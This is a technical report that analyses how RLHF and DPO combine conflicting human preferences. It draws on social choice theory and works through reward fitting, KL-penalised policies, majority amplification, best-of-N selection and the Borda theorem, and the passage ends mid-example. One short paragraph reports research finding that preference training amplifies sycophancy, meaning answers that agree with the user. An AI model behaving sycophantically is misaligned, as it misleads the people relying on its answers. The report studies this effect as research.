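# Does RLHF make a language model over-produce majority-preferred answers? A social choice analysis of trained policies

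## Preference training and the theory of voting

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and training then shifts the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. When people disagree about what makes a good answer, training still produces a single model, so it must combine their conflicting judgements by some rule, which raises a question of fairness. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting and other ways to turn many people's preferences into one decision, provides tools for identifying this rule.

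*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes a hypothetical survey on the best way to reduce income inequality. A higher minimum wage gets 55 percent of the votes, wider access to education and job training 20 percent, a universal basic income 15 percent, and lower taxes on the wealthy to stimulate job creation 10 percent. A language model picks its answers partly at random, so asking it the question a thousand times would show how often it gives each answer. The example raises the questions of how often the model should give each answer and how often it will after training on the same people's votes.

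On the first question, Slocum and colleagues ideally want the model to reflect the range of views in the population, and they count a model that picks the minimum wage 99 percent of the time as a failure. A *proportional* policy would give each answer as often as people rank it first. Proportionality is an attractive standard for matters of taste or value but a poor one for matters of fact. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that nobody wants a model to assert a misconception in half of its replies just because half of the public believes it. The inequality question involves both value and fact, since people disagree in their values and in their beliefs about what wages and taxes do.

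The second question has a more definite answer, and getting to it means following the votes through training.

### From votes to probabilities

A *policy*, written π, is the trained model treated as a probability distribution over answers to a given prompt. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI produced one, InstructGPT, from GPT-3. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers that people had written. About 40 contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. Each ranking breaks down into pairwise comparisons, with 36 in a ranking of nine answers.

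Next comes the reward model, which assigns every answer y a number r(y). To connect these numbers with votes, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which takes its name from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

P(y beats y′) = exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′)))

The gap between two answers' rewards is the logarithm of the odds that a person prefers the first answer to the second. If three people in four prefer the first, the odds are 3 to 1 and the gap is ln 3, or about 1.1. Only gaps matter, because adding the same constant to every reward changes no prediction. Fitting the model means choosing the rewards that make the observed comparisons as probable as possible. With two answers and plenty of votes, the best fit reproduces the split exactly, so at this stage a reward model trained on a 75–25 vote still predicts that 25% of people prefer the minority answer.

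Information about disagreement can also be lost before any model is fitted. According to Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, developers of many prominent systems first take a majority vote on each pair of answers and treat the margin as noise. A reward model trained on the resulting labels therefore gets no information about dissent.

The last step trains the policy to earn high reward without straying far from where it started. The starting point is the *reference policy*, π_ref, usually the model after fine-tuning on written answers. A quantity called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the distance from it: the average, over answers that the new policy gives, of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). Training then seeks the policy that maximises

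average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for having a penalty at all. It keeps the policy among the kinds of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it helps to stop the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

The best policy under this objective has a simple form:

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

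or, leaving out the constant Z that makes the probabilities sum to one, π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β). To see why, call the right-hand side q(y). A little algebra turns the objective into β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ q). The policy has no influence on Z, and a KL divergence is zero when two distributions coincide and positive otherwise, so the objective is highest when π equals q.

Two things besides the votes therefore shape the outcome. One is the reference policy, which multiplies everything. The other is β, which divides the reward before the exponential magnifies it. A reward gap of 0.1 between two answers multiplies their odds by about 2.7 when β is 0.1, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.01. Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically choose β between those two values. (Readers who go to the literature should check the notation, since Halpern and colleagues, among others,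 use β for the inverse, so that a large β there means a weak penalty.)

Rafailov and colleagues also introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which solves the formula for the reward, giving β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant, and puts that expression into the Bradley–Terry fit, where the constant cancels. Fitting the comparisons then trains the policy directly, and the best fit is the same policy that RLHF would reach with the best-fitting reward model. The survey *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) calls DPO a standard alternative for models with openly available weights, so the formula covers a good deal of current practice. The formula describes an ideal case, though, because its derivation lets the policy assign any probability to any answer, whereas a real network reuses the same parameters across all prompts and training stops short of the optimum.

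### Winners and lotteries

Voting theory starts from a *profile*, a list of the rankings people hold and the fraction of people who hold each one. An answer's *population share* is the fraction of people who rank it first. The survey's 55, 20, 15 and 10 percent are population shares, so they leave out how people rank the answers below their favourite.

Familiar voting rules take a profile of voters' rankings and return one winner. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) give an example with 23 voters and three options in which three rules elect three different winners from the same ballots. Nine voters rank B over C over A, four rank A over B over C, four rank A over C over B, four rank C over A over B, and two rank C over B over A. The Borda count, which gives two points for a first place and one for a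 second, elects C with 25 points against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs uses head-to-head contests. These form a cycle, so the rule discards the narrowest result, A's win over B, and elects B.

No better voting rule solves the problem. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that if a rule produces a consistent ranking for every possible set of voters' preferences, respects unanimous preferences, and ranks any two options only by how people compare those two, then one voter dictates the result. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) concludes from this that no way of combining differing preferences is neutral between values, but grants that Arrow's conditions do not carry over directly to RLHF, which fits continuous rewards to votes.

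A less familiar kind of rule returns a lottery, meaning a probability for each option. The simplest, called *random dictatorship*, draws one voter at random and adopts that voter's favourite, so each option's probability equals the share of voters who favour it. With the 23 ballots above, it picks B 39 percent of the time, A 35 percent and C 26 percent. With the inequality survey, the probabilities are 55, 20, 15 and 10 percent.

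A policy is a lottery in this sense. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) bases its analysis on this connection. A lottery rule maps a profile to probabilities over answers, and training maps people's votes to probabilities over answers, so the standards that theorists apply to lottery rules apply directly to trained policies. Conitzer and colleagues add a reason to want some randomness. Any single answer to a controversial question leaves out considerations on one side of the debate, so giving the same one every time may be unfair. They also mention an alternative to the lottery, in which a voting rule selects several answers and the model lists them all in one reply. Many users would probably prefer that for the inequality question, but it does not help when the model has to choose one answer, such as the ending of a story or one recommendation from a list.

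Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, set out the main limits of the comparison with elections. An election has a short, fixed list of candidates, and theorists often assume that each voter ranks them all. In RLHF the possible answers are unlimited, each rater sees only a small sample of them, and the raters may not resemble the people who will use the model. Ouyang and colleagues state that InstructGPT follows the preferences of a specific group, mostly their own contractors and researchers. Theorems about policies usually avoid these problems by assuming one prompt, a few answers and a known population. They therefore describe a best case, in which any distortion comes from the training objective, and poor sampling adds further distortion in practice.

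### What people prefer, what the reward model scores, what the policy produces

People's opinions, the reward scores and the model's behaviour can differ, although writers on RLHF sometimes treat them as one thing when they speak of a model's "preferences". Suppose 50.1 percent of people prefer one answer and 49.9 percent prefer the other. The reward model records this near-tie accurately, with a gap of 0.004 between the two scores. Yet a policy that maximises reward with no KL penalty gives the first answer every time, and Kim and colleagues point out that if a tiny share of voters changed sides, it would give the other answer every time. Someone who audited only the reward model would see the near-tie but not the policy's one-sided behaviour.

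Most of the early social-choice work, in 2023 and 2024, examined the reward model. Its best-known result, that the Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers as the Borda count would, concerns reward scores. Dai and Fleisig likewise treated the reward function as the output of the process, and restated classical requirements such as unanimity to apply to scores instead of winners. The reward model was a sensible place to start because it is where conflicting votes are first combined into one set of numbers. But the policy formula shows that much also depends on the reference policy and β, which come in afterwards.

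Later work studied the policy. Slocum and colleagues contrast their analysis with the Borda analysis, and prove that for two answers at ordinary settings the policy gives the majority's choice far more often than the share of the population that prefers it. This report calls that result *majority amplification*. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) describe a related effect, in which optimising against a learned reward strengthens a bias in the raters' votes towards answers that agree with the user. Whether agreement rises or falls depends on how reward and agreement are related among the answers that the starting model already gives, so the reward scores alone do not determine it. By June 2026 the field's survey literature took it as a premise that a reward model with good aggregation properties need not lead to a policy that has them, as Halpern and colleagues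 state.

### Disagreement and noise

A 60–40 vote can come from firm disagreement, with 60 percent of people always choosing answer A and 40 percent always choosing B, or from people who are all equally unsure and each choose A six times in ten. The standard pipeline assumes something close to the second case. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the method's statistics, explains that the usual model assigns a comparison the same probabilities no matter who makes it. A common refinement gives each rater a consistency parameter, which allows for careful and careless raters but still assumes that they share one underlying ranking.

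Raters often disagree. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. In HelpSteer2, a public dataset in which three to five people score each answer, *Diverging Preferences* (2024) finds that raters favoured different answers in 24 percent of the examples, even after setting aside cases where nobody had more than a slight preference. The cause of the disagreement is harder to establish. Slocum and colleagues cite a 37 percent disagreement rate in the dataset they train on and add that much of it is thought to be random error, while *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* cites evidence that raters' disagreements reflect real differences in what they want. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises the possibility that some raters have no preference and click on an answer because the task requires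 one.

With one comparison per person, nobody can tell these situations apart. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous, forced, one-off votes reveal the overall split and nothing more about its source. Three populations that each vote 60–40 show what a second vote adds:

| Population | Two different people disagree | One person, asked twice, gives different answers |
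|---|---|---|
| 60% always choose A, 40% always choose B | 48% | 0% |
| Everyone chooses A six times in ten | 48% | 48% |
| 20% always choose A, 80% have no preference and toss a coin | 48% | 40% |

The middle column does not change because it depends only on the split (2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48). The right-hand column does, and Saravanan and colleagues show that the gap between the two columns measures the lasting disagreement between people. Finding out how many people have no preference also requires letting them decline to choose. Using other models, Halpern and colleagues similarly find that one comparison per person cannot distinguish an indifferent population from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences, but that two comparisons per person can, under mild assumptions.

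All three populations in the table produce the same reward model and hence the same policy, but that policy does not serve them equally well. If everyone is unsure and leans slightly towards A, a model that nearly always gives A does little harm. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that some overweighting of the majority cancels error in this case, much as a majority vote does. But if 40 percent of people firmly want B, the same model gives them the answer they don't want almost every time.

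Asking people the same question twice would help settle which case applies, though Saravanan and colleagues have tried their method only on synthetic data. The method also assumes that a person's two answers are independent given that person's leanings. A rater who remembers the first answer may repeat it, and so appear to have a firm preference while being unsure.

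## Two answers and an 80–20 split

Suppose 80 percent of people prefer one answer, y, and 20 percent prefer the only alternative, y′. A proportional policy would give y in eight replies out of ten. If β is 0.1 and the starting model gives both answers equally often, the policy that preference training aims for gives y in all but about one reply in a million. This follows from Proposition 3.1 of Slocum and colleagues. If a share p of people prefers y to y′, the optimal policy satisfies

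π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · p^(1/β)

and likewise π(y′) ∝ π_ref(y′) · (1 − p)^(1/β), where ∝ means "is proportional to". A β of 0.1 raises both shares to the tenth power, and a β of 0.01 raises them to the hundredth.

### The proof

The proof starts with the reward model. Write d for the reward gap r(y) − r(y′), and σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)) for the Bradley–Terry probability that y wins a comparison. Since y wins a share p of the comparisons, the best d is the one that maximises

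p · log σ(d) + (1 − p) · log(1 − σ(d))

The slope of this expression in d is p − σ(d). It is positive while the model predicts too few wins for y and negative once it predicts too many, so the best fit has σ(d) = p. Written out in terms of the rewards, with S = exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′)), that means

exp(r(y)) = p · S and exp(r(y′)) = (1 − p) · S

The optimal policy from the previous section is π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y))^(1/β) / Z. Substituting the first expression gives π_ref(y) · p^(1/β) · S^(1/β) / Z, and the second gives the same for y′ with 1 − p in place of p. Both contain the factor S^(1/β), so it cancels when the two probabilities are scaled to sum to one, which gives the proposition. The result also applies to DPO, which has the same optimum.

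Dividing one line by the other and taking logarithms gives a form that is easier to reason with:

log [π(y)/π(y′)] = log [π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)] + (1/β) · log [p/(1 − p)]

The policy's log-odds are the starting model's log-odds plus 1/β times the log-odds of the vote. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) derives the same equation for any two answers out of many, with the reward gap in place of the vote's log-odds. The reward gap equals the vote's log-odds when there are only two answers, but the two can differ when there are three or more, as the next section discusses.

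### How much the exponent matters

If the starting model gives both answers equally often, its log-odds are zero, so the optimal policy depends only on the vote and β. The table shows how often this policy gives the majority's answer.

| Share who prefer y | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% | 100% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% | over 99.9999% | 100% |
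| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98.3% | over 99.9999% | 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% | 100% |

When β is 1, the exponent is 1 and the policy is exactly proportional. When β is above 1, the policy over-represents the minority. For example, a β of 2 turns an 80–20 vote into a 67–33 policy. With an even starting model, RLHF therefore amplifies the majority when β is below 1, and developers usually set it far below 1.

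Close votes are the most fragile. Near an even split, each percentage point adds about 0.04 to the vote's log-odds, which becomes 0.4 in the policy at β = 0.1 and 4 at β = 0.01. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) work through a case in which stressful working conditions move raters from a 50–50 split to 53–47. This widens the reward gap by only 0.12 but multiplies the policy's odds by exp(0.12/β), which is 3.3 at β = 0.1 and about 160,000 at β = 0.01. They offer the numbers as an illustration, and nobody has measured such an effect in a deployed model. Sampling error can have a similar effect. A poll of 1,000 people has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so at β = 0.01 which side the policy takes on a close question is partly luck.

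As β falls to zero, the exponent grows without limit and the policy approaches the winner-takes-all outcome of the previous section. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) described this collapse early on. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) studies a related case, in which a faulty checker sometimes rewards wrong answers. Without a penalty, either the right or the wrong answers end up with all the probability. Any positive β keeps some of both, but the smaller share approaches zero as β does.

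This makes it a little odd that Slocum and colleagues name the KL penalty as the cause of lost diversity, since removing the penalty in the two-answer case reduces diversity further. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss to the goal of maximising average reward, which the penalty counteracts. That account fits the formula better, because only the penalty keeps the policy from dropping the minority's answer. The complaint of Slocum and colleagues makes more sense as an objection to using one setting, β, to control both how spread out the policy is and how closely it follows the starting model. Their remedy, covered in a later section, separates the two.

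Could a lopsided starting model cancel the amplification? Setting the policy's odds equal to the vote's odds and solving for the starting model gives

π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′) = [p/(1 − p)]^(1 − 1/β)

For an 80–20 vote at β = 0.1, this is 4⁻⁹, or 1 to 262,144, so the starting model would have to give the popular answer only about once in 262,000 replies. A 60–40 vote requires odds of 1 to 38, and a 51–49 vote about 1 to 1.4. The starting model would therefore have to favor the minority answer on every question, and favor it more strongly when the majority is larger. There is no reason to expect a starting model to do this.

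### Does training get that far?

It is hard to say in general how far short of the optimum real training stops, but the objective gives some indication. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) shows, in its version of the proof, that a policy's shortfall in the objective equals β times its KL divergence from the optimum. Suppose the vote is 80–20, β is 0.1, and the starting model gives the two answers equally often. A policy that gives the minority's answer 1 percent of the time gives it about 10,000 times more often than the optimum does, yet its shortfall is only 0.008, compared with a reward gap of 1.39 between the two answers. The objective therefore gains almost nothing from removing that last 1 percent. A proportional policy has a shortfall of 0.23, nearly thirty times as much. The figure of 99.9999 percent is best read as "nearly always",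 but the objective does push the policy away from 80 percent.

The length of training also affects how lopsided a policy becomes. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* finds that without a penalty, under idealised dynamics, the log of the ratio between two answers' probabilities changes linearly with time. In the simplest such dynamics, each answer's probability grows at a rate equal to its reward minus the average reward. After a time t, the odds of y have grown by a factor of exp(t · d), the same factor as at the penalised optimum with β = 1/t. Stopping early therefore acts like a penalty, and a short run without a penalty can leave a policy less lopsided than a long run with one.

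The *Leum-VL Technical Report* (2026) describes training a vision-language model with the KL penalty switched off. Over 150 training steps, the measured divergence from the starting model stayed below 0.3. If that figure refers to whole answers, an even split on a typical prompt could have moved to about 87–13 at most. If it is an average per token (one of the word fragments that a model produces one at a time), as in many training logs, the limit is much looser.

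A small β also slows DPO training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises starting at 0.1 and tuning between 0.05 and 0.5, because at very small values the model may move far from the reference with hardly any signal about where to go. Experiments in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) partly support this. The DPO loss depends on β only through the product of β and the policy's shift in log-odds, so two runs that differ only in β should end at the same loss, with a proportionally larger shift in the run with the smaller β. The experiments included two runs of a 3-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons, with β = 0.005 and β = 0.015. Many developers make only one pass through the data, but even after six passes these runs had not fully converged, and their validation losses differed by up to 0.03.

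Two complications push in the opposite direction. The proof assumes that p is known, but many datasets contain only one vote on each pair of answers. A single vote looks like a 100–0 split, and the reward gap that best fits that pair alone is infinite. A model can only learn that opinion is split 80–20 by pooling votes across similar prompts. If it memorises individual votes instead, it will overstate the majority further. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes DPO as especially prone to this overfitting, because its KL constraint holds only at the optimum and does not restrain the model before it gets there.

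A network may also be unable to represent the optimal policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses this for rewards that mark each output as valid or invalid. The ideal policy keeps the starting model's variety among valid outputs. If the network cannot express that policy, a small β favours any reachable policy that produces valid outputs slightly more often, even one that always gives the same output. The analysis gives the direction of this effect but not its size. Falling short of the optimum therefore does not always leave the minority better off.

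### Reward units and current values of β

The exponent is 1/β only if rewards are in Bradley–Terry units, where a gap of 1.39 means an 80–20 vote. If every reward is multiplied by ten, the exponent becomes 10/β. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) uses this kind of scaling when retraining the small open model OLMo 2 1B. The final stages use a KL coefficient of 0.01 but multiply the score from an automatic checker by ten, so the coefficient is 0.001 relative to the original score.

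Reward models can exaggerate the gaps between answers' scores without anyone intending it. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng et al., 2026) describes an Amazon training recipe whose last stage optimises the raw scores of a publicly available reward model, minus a length penalty. On three public datasets, that reward model scored the answers people chose an average of about 4 to 7 points above the ones they rejected. Taken literally, a 4-point gap means a 98–2 vote. But in HH-RLHF, one of the three datasets, raters disagree 37 percent of the time. Votes of roughly 75–25 would produce that much disagreement, and they correspond to a gap of 1.1. A few very easy pairs could raise the average, so the comparison is only suggestive. If a reward model did assign 4 points where 1.1 was right, a nominal β of 0.1 would act like one below 0.03.

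Some algorithms discard the size of the gap altogether. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), now in wide use, samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Its standard version also divides each score by the group's standard deviation. Chang and colleagues work out the consequence for a group of G answers of which k succeed. Each success receives a push of

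√((G − k)(G − 1) / (kG))

and the reward gap appears nowhere in it. They dropped the division when training their model to search the web, because it blew up small grading errors to the size of real successes. The same arithmetic applies to a divided public. If k of the G answers are the majority's, each gets the same push whether the majority is 51 percent or 80 percent.

Slocum and colleagues base their range for β, 0.01 to 0.1, on four works published between 2022 and 2024, including the InstructGPT and DPO papers. Preference-training recipes from 2025 and 2026 have not moved far from that range, after adjusting for notation. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents a family of fully open models, lists a DPO β of 5, but the loss divides β by the number of tokens in the answer. The effective value is therefore 0.01 for two answers of 500 tokens each and 0.1 for two answers of 50 tokens each. At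 five tokens it would be 1, so in theory this recipe would be proportional for answers a few words long and would strongly favour the majority in essays. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which covers another open model, still treats β as a setting to tune for each of several versions of DPO.

Reinforcement learning recipes have used lower KL coefficients. *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026), on Hebrew-language models, reports 0.01. Chang and colleagues use 0.001 for their search training, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues call common. *AGPO* (2026), from the Chinese retailer JD, compares 0, 0.0005 and 0.001 on mathematics problems and chooses zero. In Bradley–Terry units, a β of 0.001 would turn a 51–49 vote into odds of more than 10^17 to 1. However, most of these low settings come from training stages where a program or another model checks whether the answer is correct, so there is no vote to amplify. They matter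 here mainly if developers also use them when training on preferences.

The stated β can also understate the pressure when developers periodically replace the reference policy with the latest version of the model. After each replacement, the penalty measures distance from a policy that has already shifted. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that i rounds, each trained to its optimum, give the same result as one round with β divided by i. For example, five rounds at β = 0.1 are equivalent to one round at β = 0.02.

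### One string or one view

So far "an answer" has meant a single string of text. But a model can argue for a higher minimum wage in countless wordings, and a survey measures support for the view, whatever the wording. Let A stand for all the strings that voice the majority's view and B for all those that voice the minority's. Adding up the policy formula over each class gives

π(A)/π(B) = [π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)] · [M_A/M_B]

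where M_A is the average of exp(r(y)/β) over the strings in A, weighted by how often the starting model gives them, and M_B is the same for B.

If all strings in A have one reward and all strings in B another, each class's average is exp(r/β), where r is the reward for that class. The ratio M_A/M_B is then [p/(1 − p)]^(1/β), so the two-answer formula holds for views as it did for strings. An 80–20 vote at β = 0.1 still gives a ratio of about a million to one, even if no single wording has more than a tiny probability. Within each class, the relative probabilities of the strings don't change because, as GX-Chen and colleagues point out, two answers with equal rewards keep the ratio they had in the starting model, whatever β is. A policy can therefore express one opinion nearly all the time and still phrase it in as many ways as before.

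Slocum and colleagues suggest that where people have no strong preference between two synonyms, the optimal policy would use one of them nearly all the time. But if people are truly indifferent, the vote is 50–50 and training leaves the starting model's mix unchanged. The effect they describe requires a slight preference and a small β. With a 51–49 vote, the policy uses the preferred synonym 98 percent of the time at β = 0.01 but only 60 percent at β = 0.1.

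When rewards differ within a class, the outcome can reverse. Suppose the starting model produces A-strings and B-strings equally often, and all the A-strings are equally good. Of the B-strings, 999 in 1,000 lose to an A-string by 80–20, but one in 1,000 is so well put that it wins by 75–25. A random A-string beats a random B-string in almost exactly 80 percent of comparisons, and at β = 1 the policy also produces A-strings 80 percent of the time. At β = 0.1 it produces B-strings 98 percent of the time, because the well-put B-string's 3-to-1 advantage over an A-string is raised to the tenth power, giving a factor of about 59,000 that outweighs its rarity. B-strings become more common than A-strings once β falls below about 0.16.

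The majority's view would normally have some well-written versions too. If quality varies in the same way within both views, it multiplies M_A and M_B by the same factor, which cancels. The simple formula then holds again, with p as the vote between equally well-written answers. That vote is more lopsided than the average over random pairs, because differences in quality decide some of those pairs and pull the average towards 50–50. Using the average vote in the formula therefore underestimates the amplification.

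Shapira and colleagues prove a general theorem that covers all these cases. Let g(y) be any measurable feature of an answer, for example 1 if it voices view A and 0 if not. Then, converting their notation (they write β for the inverse), the change from the starting model to the optimal policy is

average of g under π − average of g under π_ref = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

where the covariance is over answers drawn from the starting model. Training makes a feature more common exactly when answers that have it tend to carry larger exponential weights. With two single answers, an even starting model and an 80–20 vote at β = 0.1, setting r(y′) to zero makes the covariance about 262,144 and Z about 524,288. The ratio is a half, which lifts the majority's answer from 50 percent to nearly 100.

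For a yes-or-no feature, the class with the larger average of exp(r/β), the quantities M_A and M_B above, gains probability. When the penalty is strong, exp(r/β) is nearly linear in r, so the class with the higher average reward gains. When the penalty is weak, the few highest-reward answers in each class largely determine its average. Shapira and colleagues warn that a small number of very high-reward answers can therefore reverse the direction of the change as optimisation gets stronger, as happens in the example of the well-put B-string.

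They also relate the average reward to the votes. If Bradley–Terry fits, the class with the higher average reward is the one with the higher average log-odds of winning across all mixed pairs, which contain one answer from each class. That class can still have the lower average vote share. Suppose A-strings win 60–40 in nine mixed pairs out of ten and lose 99–1 in the tenth. They win 54 percent of all votes, but their average log-odds are −0.09, so the reward model scores them lower on average, and training can make them less common even though they win most comparisons.

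Shapira and colleagues measure amplification relative to the starting model, whereas majority amplification compares the policy with the population. The two measures can give different results. Suppose 51 percent of people prefer an answer that the starting model gives 1 percent of the time. Training at β = 0.1 raises that rate to about 1.5 percent, which is an increase under their theorem but still far below the majority's 51 percent share.

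### Picking the best of N

A reward model can also steer a language model without further training. In best-of-N selection, the starting model writes N answers and the system returns the one with the highest reward. With two possible answers, the minority's comes out only if all N drafts happen to be it, so the majority's answer appears with probability

1 − π_ref(y′)^N

The formula does not contain p, so the result depends on which answer the reward model scores higher but not on the size of the gap. From an even starting model, two drafts give the majority's answer 75 percent of the time, four give it 94 percent and ten give it 99.9 percent, whether the vote is 51–49 or 80–20. Three drafts give it 87.5 percent of the time, which is fairly close to an 80 percent majority's share but far above a 51 percent majority's. Because each N gives the same result for both votes, no single N can match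 both shares.

This is because selection uses only the ranking of the rewards. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) gives the general formula for the probability of an answer y, F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N, where F(y) is the chance that a draft scores no higher than y and F⁻(y) is the chance that it scores strictly lower. For the majority's answer these are 1 and π_ref(y′), which gives the expression above. The paper also shows that best-of-N matches KL-penalised training on a different reward, based on where an answer ranks among the starting model's drafts. Shapira and colleagues prove a matching version of their covariance theorem, with a power of that rank in place of exp(r/β). This version describes best-of-N exactly, whereas the result for training assumes that the optimiser has converged.

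Best-of-N is also much less likely than the optimal policy to return rare, excellent answers. In the earlier example, one B-string in 1,000 beat everything else, and these strings led the optimal policy at β = 0.1 to give view B 98 percent of the time. The chance that 16 drafts include such a string is 0.8 percent, so best-of-16 gives view A about 99 percent of the time. An even chance of finding one would take nearly 1,400 drafts. Reinforcement learning has a similar limitation because it learns from answers the model produces, so in practice it may take a long time to reach an optimum that depends on rare strings.

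In a variant of best-of-N, the size of the majority affects the result again. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses this variant, which picks among the drafts at random with weights exp(r/λ), where λ plays the role of β. As the number of drafts grows, the results approach the KL-penalised optimum, and as λ shrinks, they approach ordinary best-of-N. With λ = 1, an even starting model and an 80–20 vote, two drafts give the majority's answer 65 percent of the time, and more drafts raise the figure towards 80 percent.

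## Three or more answers, and when the majority's favourite loses

Most questions have more than two possible answers. The two-answer formula carries over to them only if people's preferences fit together in a particular way, and Slocum and colleagues state the condition in an appendix. They assume the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to longer lists. A person choosing a favourite from any list picks answer y with probability exp(r(y)) divided by the sum of exp(r) over everything on the list. For the full list, that probability is y's population share, s(y), so exp(r(y)) is proportional to s(y). Putting this into the formula for the optimal policy gives

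π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · s(y)^(1/β)

which is the two-answer result with s(y) in place of p.

In the inequality survey, the shares were 55, 20, 15 and 10 percent. If β is 0.1 and the starting model gives the four answers equally often, the optimal policy recommends a higher minimum wage 99.996 percent of the time. Education and job training appears in about four of every 100,000 replies, and lower taxes on the wealthy in about four of every 100 million. An answer can dominate without majority support. With shares of 30, 25, 25 and 20 percent, the leading answer would appear 75 percent of the time at β = 0.1 and practically always at β = 0.01.

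Plackett–Luce is a strong assumption, though. It implies that when an answer drops off the list, its supporters divide among the remaining answers in proportion to those answers' shares. Under this assumption, 61 percent (55 out of 90) of the people who favour lower taxes on the wealthy would have a higher minimum wage as their second choice, but in reality most people who favour lower taxes on the wealthy would probably put it last.

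A perfect Bradley–Terry fit does not guarantee the formula either. Suppose half of the public ranks A first, C second and B third, while the other half ranks B first, C second and A third. Every pair of answers splits the public 50–50, so equal rewards fit the votes exactly and training does not change the starting model's mix of answers. If the starting model gives all three answers equally often, the trained policy gives C a third of the time at every β, even though nobody ranks C first.

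### The Borda theorem

Without the Plackett–Luce assumption, an answer's reward depends on its *Borda score*, the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to another answer drawn at random. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by Borda score, however people's preferences differ. They assume unlimited data, that every pair is compared equally often, and that the reward model can give any answer any score.

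The proof extends the two-answer argument. Write P(y, z) for the share of people who prefer y to z. For a single pair, the slope of the fit in r(y) was P(y, z) − σ(r(y) − r(z)). Now r(y) appears in one such term for every rival z, and at the best fit the slopes add up to zero:

Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ P(y, z)

where both sums run over y's rivals. The right-hand side is y's Borda score times the number of rivals. Now add one half to both sides, as if each answer had also tied with itself. The left-hand side becomes f(r(y)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all the answers, y included. The function f is the same for every answer and rises with t, so a higher Borda score always goes with a higher reward.

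The result is older than RLHF. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it, as did several others, all assuming that the votes came from a Bradley–Terry model. Anderson and colleagues dropped that assumption in 2009.

An answer that won every comparison would get an infinite reward, so Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large rewards. This penalty does not change the Borda order.

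With two answers, the Borda score of y is p. With more, it averages y's results over pairwise comparisons that may have little to do with one another. Halpern and colleagues note that, at the optimum, the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) also follows the Borda order. The theorem gives only that order, so finding how much training changes an answer's probability requires solving the equations for the rewards.

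The Borda theorem describes an ideal fit, in which the reward model is free to give each answer any score. Real reward models are more constrained. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Micha, 2025) summarises how a reward that is a weighted sum of fixed features can rank an answer below another that every rater likes less, which a Borda count would never do. Halpern and colleagues explain that the same weights have to serve all comparisons, so the comparisons with the largest effect on the loss can reverse a unanimous preference.

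### Five voters and three colours

The average can put the majority's favourite second. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five people choose a colour. Two rank red first, green second and blue third. The other three rank blue first, red second and green third. Blue, the majority's favourite, beats both red and green by three votes to two. This makes blue a *Condorcet winner*, an answer that beats every other one head to head. A rule is *Condorcet-consistent* if it always picks the Condorcet winner when there is one.

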